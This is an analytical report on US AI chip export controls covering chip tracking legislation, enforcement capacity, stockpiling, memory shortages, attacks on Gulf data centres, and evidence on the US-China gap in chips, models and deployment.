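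The 100,000 chips are a small start. Even if all of them were B300s, they would amount to about 230,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% of the AI compute that designers had sold by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. Nvidia is also policing its own customers. It can refuse to supply a neocloud that will not install the tool, but each refusal loses it a sale.

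The Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this kind. The version introduced in May 2025 set a six-month deadline for requiring location verification on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the commerce secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled chips sent to or moved within any foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been diverted, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible when the act becomes law.

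Commerce could choose from mechanisms of very different strength, including location signals, on-site audits and company statements. A buyer who lied on a licence application can lie again in a statement, so a rule that accepted statements alone would add little. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the act's call for "periodic" audits and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or on very short notice. The criticism is fair, because an operator who knows the date of an audit can prepare.

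In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could implement them. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Two weeks later it decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes it hard to maintain that software checks are infeasible, though it may still be difficult to stop a determined owner from bypassing them.

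Negotiators considered this act and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill. Techkoll reports that the text now before Congress includes three acts on chip exports to China. Two are the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, so the third is presumably this one.

### Objections to tracking

Companies may not want Nvidia or the US government to know where all their hardware is, since that can reveal business plans or the site of a sensitive facility, though buyers of licensed chips have usually already told BIS where they will install them. The timing procedure needs only the chip's identity, a signature and a time, so it does not have to read the customer's data or model. A tool that also collects server data can reveal much more, so the strength of the privacy objection depends on what the tool sends and who may keep it.

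The security objection is harder to answer. Attackers can probe any new function that responds to outside messages, and the same flaw could affect millions of chips. Designers can limit the danger by having the chip respond to location requests without letting the server change or disable it. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips already contain keys for proving their identity, so the check need not add much hardware. But an attacker who stole keys or took over the server could make diverted chips appear to be in the right place, or make chips that had not been diverted appear to be missing.

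Tracking requirements could also make buyers lose trust in American chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and referred to American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and nobody has published evidence of one in the H20. But foreign buyers cannot easily confirm what is inside a chip, and a law requiring tracking would make such denials less convincing.

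Beijing also wanted to help Huawei and was discouraging purchases of American chips, so it would probably have found grounds for suspicion without any tracking proposal. The more important risk is that buyers in places such as Malaysia or the Gulf will switch to other suppliers. They have few alternatives while advanced chips are scarce, and some might gladly accept a location check if it got them a licence sooner. They may become less willing if Chinese chips become competitive.

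### The bureau's staff and budget

Location checks would produce leads, but people would still have to follow them up. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. The budget pays for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The bureau had fewer than 600 employees in 2024. CNAS noted in 2025 that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

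Nvidia took in $89 billion from data centres in one recent quarter, or almost $1 billion a day. At that rate, it earns BIS's annual budget in about six hours. This comparison overstates how much BIS has to monitor, since much of that revenue comes from American companies whose data centres at home need no export licence. But if only a tenth of the sales carried a serious risk of diversion, BIS would still have to monitor about $36 billion of chips a year.

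Heavy penalties can partly make up for a low chance of detection. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction. Suppose a smuggler resells chips for 50% more than they cost, and pays the maximum fine and makes no profit if caught. With a probability p of being caught, the expected gain as a share of the cost is

0.5 × (1 − p) − 2p

which is positive whenever p is below 20%. Prison sentences of up to 20 years add to the deterrent, but only for people whom American courts can reach. The Department of Justice reports that monetary penalties have risen eighteenfold compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers all export control cases, so it does not show how much of the increase came from chips.

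The speed of enforcement also matters, because chips lose much of their value within a few years. Commerce took about two years after opening its investigation of Megaspeed to put the company on the Entity List, longer than Nvidia's best chips take to double in speed. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the listing, but only after investigators asked for its records.

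## Building reserves of chips and securing future supply

Buyers who expect to lose access to chips, or to wait a long time for them, try to secure them early. "Stockpiling" can mean at least four ways of doing this. A company can buy finished chips before a ban, hold parts for later production, or sign contracts for capacity that has not been built yet. A government can own computing capacity itself.

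### Chips bought before a ban

High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that funded DeepSeek, built the best-known early stockpile, a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, before the October 2022 rules. China's internet giants bought later and on a larger scale. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. The October 2023 rules covered the A800, and the US government applied them to Nvidia within days rather than after the planned 30. The chips ordered for 2024 had not yet been delivered and now needed a licence.

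Much the same happened with the H20 in 2025. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that April, and could not ship another $2.5 billion after the US government began requiring a licence. At roughly $12,000 each, $4.6 billion buys about 380,000 H20s. Together they have the computing speed of only about 57,000 H100s, although their fast memory makes them more useful than that for inference.

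### Parts and machines held for later production

Huawei's reserve consisted largely of parts called dies, the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. Gregory Allen of CSIS, citing government officials, wrote in March 2025 that Huawei had used front companies to obtain more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies made by TSMC. The newer Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, and Allen reported that about 75% of 910C chips survived packaging, so 2 million dies would yield about 750,000 finished chips.

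Each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had acquired 13 million stacks, mainly from Samsung, before the United States restricted HBM sales. Packaging a million pairs of dies would use 8 million stacks and leave 5 million for dies from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The die and memory counts are both outside estimates, since Huawei keeps the actual numbers secret. But Reuters independently reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's memory, and that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year.

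If the estimates are right, the TSMC dies were equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, or three to four quarters of Huawei's shipments at their late-2025 pace. Some of those shipments probably used stockpiled TSMC dies, in which case the shipment figures overstate how much China can make without them.

China also bought chipmaking machines early. Its share of ASML's system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in the first half of 2024, though ASML attributed part of the rise to a backlog of older orders. Machines are a more durable reserve than chips because they can produce wafers for many years, as long as their manufacturer keeps servicing them.

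### Contracts for future capacity

Companies that face no ban mostly secure supply by contract. In a November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The total is about four times the $220 billion Amazon plans to invest in 2026.

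The commitments are also far larger than Anthropic's current spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If spending stayed at that quarterly rate, or about $40 billion a year, the $895 billion in commitments would cover 22 years, but it would cover only about two and a half if spending kept growing fourfold a year. Anthropic has evidently committed itself either to several years of growth close to its recent rate or to a longer period of slower growth.

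Long contracts protect a developer from having to buy compute at the current month's price. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. But under a long contract, the supplier may still finish a data centre late or fail to get chips for it, and the buyer may owe money for capacity it no longer needs. Contracts also protect much better against a tight market than against an embargo, which can make delivery illegal. A contract can also give the supplier influence over the developer.

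### Computing capacity that governments own

Governments own little AI compute by comparison. One of the largest government-owned supercomputers is El Capitan, which the US uses for classified nuclear weapons research. Its 44,544 AMD processors amount to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly the computing power Nvidia shipped in a day and a half in late 2025.

Some national GPU pools belong largely to private companies. India pays private providers to offer much of its pool's capacity to approved users at subsidised rates, which guarantees access while the contracts last. Ornn Compute's *On Sovereign Compute* cites this pool of more than 38,000 GPUs as an example of governments stockpiling capacity, but the government would not have the chips if a provider left.

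A state can also claim private computing capacity in an emergency. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of others. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States, so that power probably matters more than any computer the government owns.

### Why chips store badly

A stored chip falls further behind newer ones every year, unlike stored oil, which is as useful after ten years as on the day it arrived. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the release prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled about every 5 years and their power consumption about every 15 years, while their 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. At these rates, speed per dollar doubles in about two years and speed per watt in about 19 months. A company that buys a chip two years before it needs it pays about twice as much for each operation than if it had waited,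 and uses more than twice the electricity for the same work, which is a serious drawback where power is scarce.

The world's stock of compute is also growing fast, so a hoard quickly becomes a smaller share of it. If the world's stock grows by a factor g each year, a hoard that starts at 10% of the total has a share after t years of

10% / g^t

The latest measurement, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026, is 2.6-fold growth in a year. At that rate, the hoard's share falls from 10% to 3.8% after one year and 1.5% after two. To stay at 10%, the holder would have to buy 1.6 times its original hoard in the first year.

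Epoch AI also found that the compute in newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. This figure measures quarterly additions, not total capacity, but the total will eventually grow at the same rate if additions keep growing at a steady rate. An older Epoch AI estimate, which reflects faster growth earlier in the boom, put the growth of total capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a fixed stockpile that started at 10% of the total would have fallen to 0.9% in two years.

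A stockpile's share of the world's capacity to run AI agents may shrink even faster. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew nearly twice as much as the world's 8-bit compute. At that rate, a 10% share falls to 2.2% in a year, assuming the gain comes from newer hardware and not from software that old chips can also run.

A stockpile of chips can still do as much computing as before when its share of total computing power shrinks, so the smaller share matters most to a holder that wants to stay near the frontier of AI.

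### How long chips stay useful

Companies depreciate chips, spreading their cost over their expected useful life. Kshirsagar argued in *Lifespan of AI Chips* in October 2025 that chips last one to three years, while companies depreciate them over five to six. The choice has a large effect on reported profits, since the annual charge for $40 billion of hardware is $13.3 billion over three years but $6.7 billion over six. Kshirsagar thinks the lower charge lets large cloud companies and their allied developers sell AI services below their true long-run cost and lock in customers.

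His evidence that chips wear out this quickly is weak. It rests largely on an unnamed Google architect, who reportedly said that heavily used GPUs last one to two years, or three at most. Meta's published data from training Llama 3 in 2024 suggests a longer life. Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty GPU memory over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the annual loss would have been about 9%, and at that rate three quarters of the chips would have survived three years.

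Kshirsagar's better argument is that chips become obsolete. He notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs inference four to five times as fast as the H100, so an old chip can lose its commercial value while it still works. Companies disagree about how soon this happens. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half. Depreciation schedules are forecasts by companies that benefit from reporting higher profits, so rental prices are better evidence.

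Those prices have both fallen and risen. Amazon cut the price of renting its H100 servers by up to 44% in June 2025. In January 2026 it raised the price of reserved H200 servers by about 15%, to roughly $5 an hour per chip. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November 2025 that its A100s, a 2020 design, were fully booked, and that it had rented out a batch of H100s again at 95% of the original price. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, but Amazon's price rise also suggests that customers still wanted older chips.

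Running costs help to explain this. An H200 uses up to 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 with cooling and other overheads. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 11 cents an hour. The rental price could therefore fall a long way before the owner switched the chip off, unless a newer chip needed its space or power. An estimated life of one to three years looks too short while compute is scarce, but six years could prove too long if supply catches up with demand.

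### When hoarding still pays

A buyer who expects a ban has to compare buying early with what it could get after the ban, which may be a slower domestic chip or a smuggled one. If the cost of each operation halves every two years, a chip bought T years early costs 2^(T/2) times as much per operation as one bought when needed. If smuggled chips cost 50% more than legal ones, buying early is cheaper for any chip needed within about 14 months (1.17 years), because 2^(1.17/2) is about 1.5. This estimate leaves out financing costs, which count against buying early, and the work a chip can do in the meantime, which counts in favour. Most buyers would install their chips at once, so their reserve would be chips already running in data centres.

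Companies that fear a shortage have similar reasons to hold chips and reserve capacity. Epoch AI warned that a "compute crunch" was likely near if current trends continued, especially for long agent tasks, and that it would raise the price of access to the most capable models. In such a market, even ageing chips can be worth keeping, and capacity reserved at last year's lower price is worth even more.

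### The memory shortage

Memory has been one of the tightest parts of the supply chain in 2026. SK hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold all its memory output for the following year, and Micron said in December that it had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In January, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55–60% in a single quarter.

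AI causes shortages of ordinary memory partly because HBM takes up so much factory capacity. Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as standard memory for the same number of bits. A producer that switches a wafer to HBM therefore gives up about three bits of ordinary memory for each bit of HBM it gains, and phone and laptop makers compete for what remains.

AI chip designers can outbid those buyers. Ornn Compute attributes over 60% of the production cost of Nvidia's B200 to HBM, though an Epoch AI analysis it cites puts memory at about half of the $6,400 total. Even at double the price, that memory would add only $3,200 to the cost of a chip that sells for $30,000 or more. Nvidia can absorb that increase, but a shortage of HBM would still limit how many chips it can finish.

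Memory also keeps its value better than processors because it improves more slowly, and a shortage can raise the price of stored memory. Hoarding makes a shortage worse, since buyers who fear one order more than they need. In October 2025, OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK hynix with a target of up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, which press reports put at about 40% of world output. This was not a firm order, but a target that large gives other buyers a strong reason to order early.

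### Priority for American buyers

Some American legislators wanted to give domestic buyers first claim on scarce chips. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, would have required companies seeking to export advanced chips to China or another country under an American arms embargo to certify that American customers had first refusal. Companies would also have had to show that they had no backlog of American orders and were not offering the foreign buyer better terms.

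Nvidia said the act was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" because the company did not deprive American customers to serve others. Microsoft, a large buyer of those chips, supported the act. Congress left it out of the final bill that December, but the January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China included weaker safeguards for American customers.

Giving American buyers first refusal would not increase the world's supply of chips. If American companies wanted every chip Nvidia could make, the act would work almost like a ban on exports to China, but if chips were plentiful it would mostly add paperwork. It would also favour the largest buyers, which can pay at short notice, over American startups and universities.

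### Compute futures

Financial contracts can protect buyers from price rises without anyone storing chips. Ornn Compute argues for a futures market in GPU time, and could benefit from one because it sells compute price indices. It notes that oil futures appeared within a decade of the 1973 embargo, after prices had quadrupled, while liquefied natural gas moved more slowly from 20-year contracts towards spot trading and benchmark prices.

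Suppose a developer will need a million GPU-hours next year and fixes its cost at $2.5 million by buying cash-settled futures at $2.50 an hour. If the market price rises to $4, the developer pays $1.5 million more than that for its compute and receives $1.5 million from the futures. If the price falls to $1.50, it saves $1 million on compute and loses the same amount on the futures.

Such a market needs a price that everyone trusts, and Ornn Compute concedes that no universal benchmark exists. The value of an hour on an H100 depends on the connections between chips, the location and the length of the contract. Compute is also more like electricity than oil because an unused hour is lost. Traders can buy cheap oil, store it and sell it later, which keeps futures prices roughly in line with current ones. They can't do this with GPU-hours, so futures prices for compute would depend more on guesses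 about supply and demand.

Cash-settled futures would help a startup or a lender plan its budget, but they would do little for a country facing an embargo. The country would be paid when prices rose, but there might still be nobody allowed to sell it chips.

### Where the capacity sits

A reserve of compute is useful only while its data centre has power, cooling and a network connection, so its location matters more than that of an oil depot. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The rest includes compute in the Gulf. Before the 2026 war, CSIS warned that data centres there could become targets, as oil facilities had. It cited the 2019 drone attack that disrupted nearly half of Saudi Arabia's oil production, and the damage to four Red Sea cables in 2024 that disrupted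 about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

The warning proved correct within weeks. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three availability zones (separate groups of data centres) in Amazon's UAE region. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

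*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS announced in September that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data that was still accessible. They could do this because Amazon had capacity there. Backups cannot replace lost chips, however, and spare capacity may be hard to find during a shortage.

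Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) likewise blames Washington for making the sites serve both military and civilian purposes. A combatant's justification is weak evidence of its motives, but this one suggests that foreign-owned data centres may attract attacks because of who owns and uses them.

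In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first phase of the five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi. The video included a map of the site's supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. By September the UAE was revising its plans, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). The one-gigawatt first phase would continue with extra protection, but the rest would probably be spread across the country. Officials were considering missile and drone interceptors, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned.

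Spreading the chips out would limit what one attack could destroy, but it would also make the campus less useful for training large models, because training them requires chips to be close together. Putting the chips underground would make them harder to monitor by satellite.

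## Judging whether export controls have worked

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV lithography machines out of China, and has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without these controls, so any verdict on them relies on an estimate. People who say the controls have worked may mean that they have slowed Chinese chipmaking, weakened Chinese models, limited how widely China can deploy those models, or reduced the market share of Chinese suppliers.

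*How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) concludes that the controls severely hindered Chinese chipmaking and kept Chinese AI hardware out of foreign markets. It also concludes that they did little to hold back the quality of Chinese models, but may have limited their deployment. These conclusions still look roughly right, although newer evidence complicates each of them.

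### Chipmaking

The case for success is strongest in chipmaking, because the controls blocked a specific machine. China would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had allowed the sale. SMIC has had to use older equipment. Epoch AI estimates in a 2026 study of Huawei's chips that SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin generation fits about 224 million.

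AI Frontiers goes further and suggests that SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC, if it had had EUV machines. That is more doubtful, because Samsung has EUV machines and still holds only about 6% of contract chipmaking.

Analysts usually judge China's output by Huawei, its leading AI chip designer. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, collected forecasts of output in 2026. They ranged from 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300-equivalents for Huawei, compared with 6.89 million for US companies. The low figure came from SemiAnalysis, which expected manufacturing bottlenecks to more than halve Huawei's output, and the high one came from Bloomberg. IFP also cited reports that 5–20% of Huawei's AI chips came out usable, compared with a likely 60–80% of Nvidia's. It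 estimated that China would make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

Epoch AI's newer median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. Measured by TPP, that equals about 250,000 B300s, well above the top of IFP's range.

Most of the difference comes from one chip, the Ascend 950PR, which makes up half of the 1.5 million and uses slower, more ordinary memory instead of HBM. Without it, Huawei's output would be about 140,000 B300-equivalents, within IFP's reported range. The 950PR suits the stage of inference in which a model processes its input, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It is much less suited to generating the answer. The memory shortage therefore seems to have been about as severe as expected, but Huawei found a partial way around it.

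Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of the remaining chips will use stockpiled HBM or HBM smuggled in during 2025, 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, and 80,000 will use newly smuggled HBM. If so, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips need foreign memory that it can no longer buy legally, and the stockpile should run out this year. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

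The shortage also explains why Epoch AI expects the gap to remain so wide. In 2026, it estimates, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute out of each gigabyte. Together these make a gap of

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11-fold, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to about ninefold, so the total is still about 100. Huawei would then be making about 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM. These figures depend on SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. They also assume that Huawei gets at least 65% of that output, although other Chinese chip designers want it too. The gap is narrower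 in memory bandwidth, at 71-fold in 2026 and 32-fold in 2028, and for much of inference that is the better measure.

Processor dies are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that SMIC would soon have more than enough capacity to meet Huawei's needs.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production have been unreliable. In mid-2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, used a deliberately aggressive assumption of 800,000, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make 800,000 in 2025. Part of the discrepancy is probably due to Huawei's continued use of dies made by TSMC, which a forecast of Chinese factory capacity would miss.

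McGuire's conclusion still holds. Even on his aggressive assumptions, Huawei would produce only 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI estimates just under 4%, or 6% at the extreme. The available data therefore show that China makes far less AI compute than American companies do, but not exactly how much of the gap is due to the controls, since TSMC and Nvidia were ahead before the controls began.

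### Models

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. The most useful measurements give the number of months since an American model reached the level of the best Chinese one. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills. It looks at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the strongest of these are now mostly Chinese.

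| Measured by | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |

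AISI had measured a gap of 6–10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025. Epoch AI's scores suggest that the gap in months has since shrunk mostly because American models were improving faster, rather than because Chinese models were catching up. Faster improvement means that the same gap in points takes less time to cover. In late 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145 on Epoch's index and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, a gap of 9 points. The average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 is nearly the same, at 8 points.

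Press reports tend to use percentages instead. Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. These figures don't form a series, and a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% compared with 78% on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language.

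CAISI avoids this problem by estimating one ability score for each model and one difficulty score for each task. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the task's difficulty. CAISI then rescales the scores so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

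Developers' own results are more flattering. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks the company chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so a developer could not easily have trained on the answers to those two.

The same thing happened with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). British and American government testers jointly assessed its hacking skills a week later and found it well behind the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

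One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models reached it in 20 on average.

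The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models.

The comparison has limits. The testers disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions are less useful to an attacker. They ran only a selection of tests on Kimi K3 because of the way they had to access it. Nobody defended the simulated network. Kimi K3's weakness in hacking also may not extend to other skills. In July it ranked third in the world on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth,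 according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

### Why fewer chips did not mean much weaker models

Chinese developers have come close to US models with much smaller training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Its more speculative estimates are 7 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 2 points below Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. Waste at xAI doesn't fully explain this, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 6 points lower than a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025, despite using about as much compute.

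Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint for AI development, because developers can work around a hardware shortage with better algorithms. It attributes DeepSeek's success to optimised memory management and synthetic data (training text that other models generate). This repeats the efficiency objection. The figures support its factual part but do not show that the controls had no effect, because the same developers might have matched or passed American models if they had also had ten times the compute.

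CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* offers another reason why the controls might not have constrained China yet. It projected that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million for the United States, but argues against comparing these totals because China needs only enough chips in one place for one leading laboratory. CSIS thought China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest in the United States at the time. By 2030, though, a single frontier model might need millions of chips, and CSIS expects China's mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips to fall short.

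The total exaggerates China's position because it includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips. If all of these were H20s, their combined computing speed would equal that of only 285,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 also give little sign that China concentrated its chips as CSIS describes. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a large model by Chinese standards, used about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3% as much as Grok 4. China may have had enough chips for a much larger training run, but its companies seem to have divided them among many developers and uses.

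A third possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The US government accuses Chinese developers of doing this on an "industrial scale" with American models. If so, some of the compute behind Chinese models is American, and chip controls cannot stop it. Distilled models would look unusually efficient, as Chinese models do, and would stay a few months behind because their developers have to wait for the next model to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may fit too, since American models often refuse to produce attacks, which leaves less to copy. But good engineering and published research would also produce efficient models that trail the leaders, so benchmark scores cannot show how much each contributed. The developers' training data could show this,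 but they do not publish it.

### Deployment

Chinese executives have complained for years about a lack of advanced chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After releasing R1 in early 2025, DeepSeek had to restrict access to the service that lets other companies use its models, presumably because it lacked the compute to meet demand. That year Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested that a lack of advanced chips could slow AI adoption by making inference scarcer or more expensive. McGuire notes that DeepSeek's December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model still described compute as a constraint. Moonshot's reported dependence on rented Nvidia chips is also consistent with a shortage.

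Such consistent complaints are hard to dismiss, but American developers are short of chips too. A shortage in China is evidence that the controls work only to the extent that it is worse than the shortage elsewhere. Spending suggests that it is. American cloud companies were investing seven times as much as their Chinese competitors in late 2025, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to rise to nine by 2027. McGuire thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies cannot get enough chips to fill more data centres. Their smaller revenues may also be part of the reason.

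However, AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be sitting unused. Many belong to state-owned companies that manage their data centres badly. Some of these companies may have bought chips for political reasons, perhaps partly because the controls convinced Beijing that chips were important. Chips in a badly run data centre do not help DeepSeek, so China can have idle chips and a real shortage at the same time.

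Chinese models are also cheap. AISI estimated that a long test run on its simulated network cost $1.19 at advertised prices with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A company with far too few chips to meet demand would normally charge more, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so other companies can offer the same model and compete on price.

The best evidence would be rental prices for the same chip in China and elsewhere over several years. A lasting premium in China would be a fairly direct measure of the extra scarcity there. Without such figures, the executives' statements show that a lack of chips limits Chinese companies, but not how many users or products those companies have lost because of the controls.

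### Market share

Chinese suppliers of AI hardware have hardly any market share outside China. As of December 2025, McGuire knew of no evidence that a Chinese company owned and operated a large AI data centre abroad. AI Frontiers found only one announced deal, for 3,000 Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. The controls are probably a major reason for this, since Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers in China.

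Inside China, Nvidia has lost ground to domestic chipmakers. Eyeonchina's newsletter *Where Are They Now* reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95% to under 60%, and that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from less than 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Huawei was on course for the largest share of that market in 2026. Huawei expected $12 billion of revenue from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion the year before. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, which is about $12 billion every ten days.

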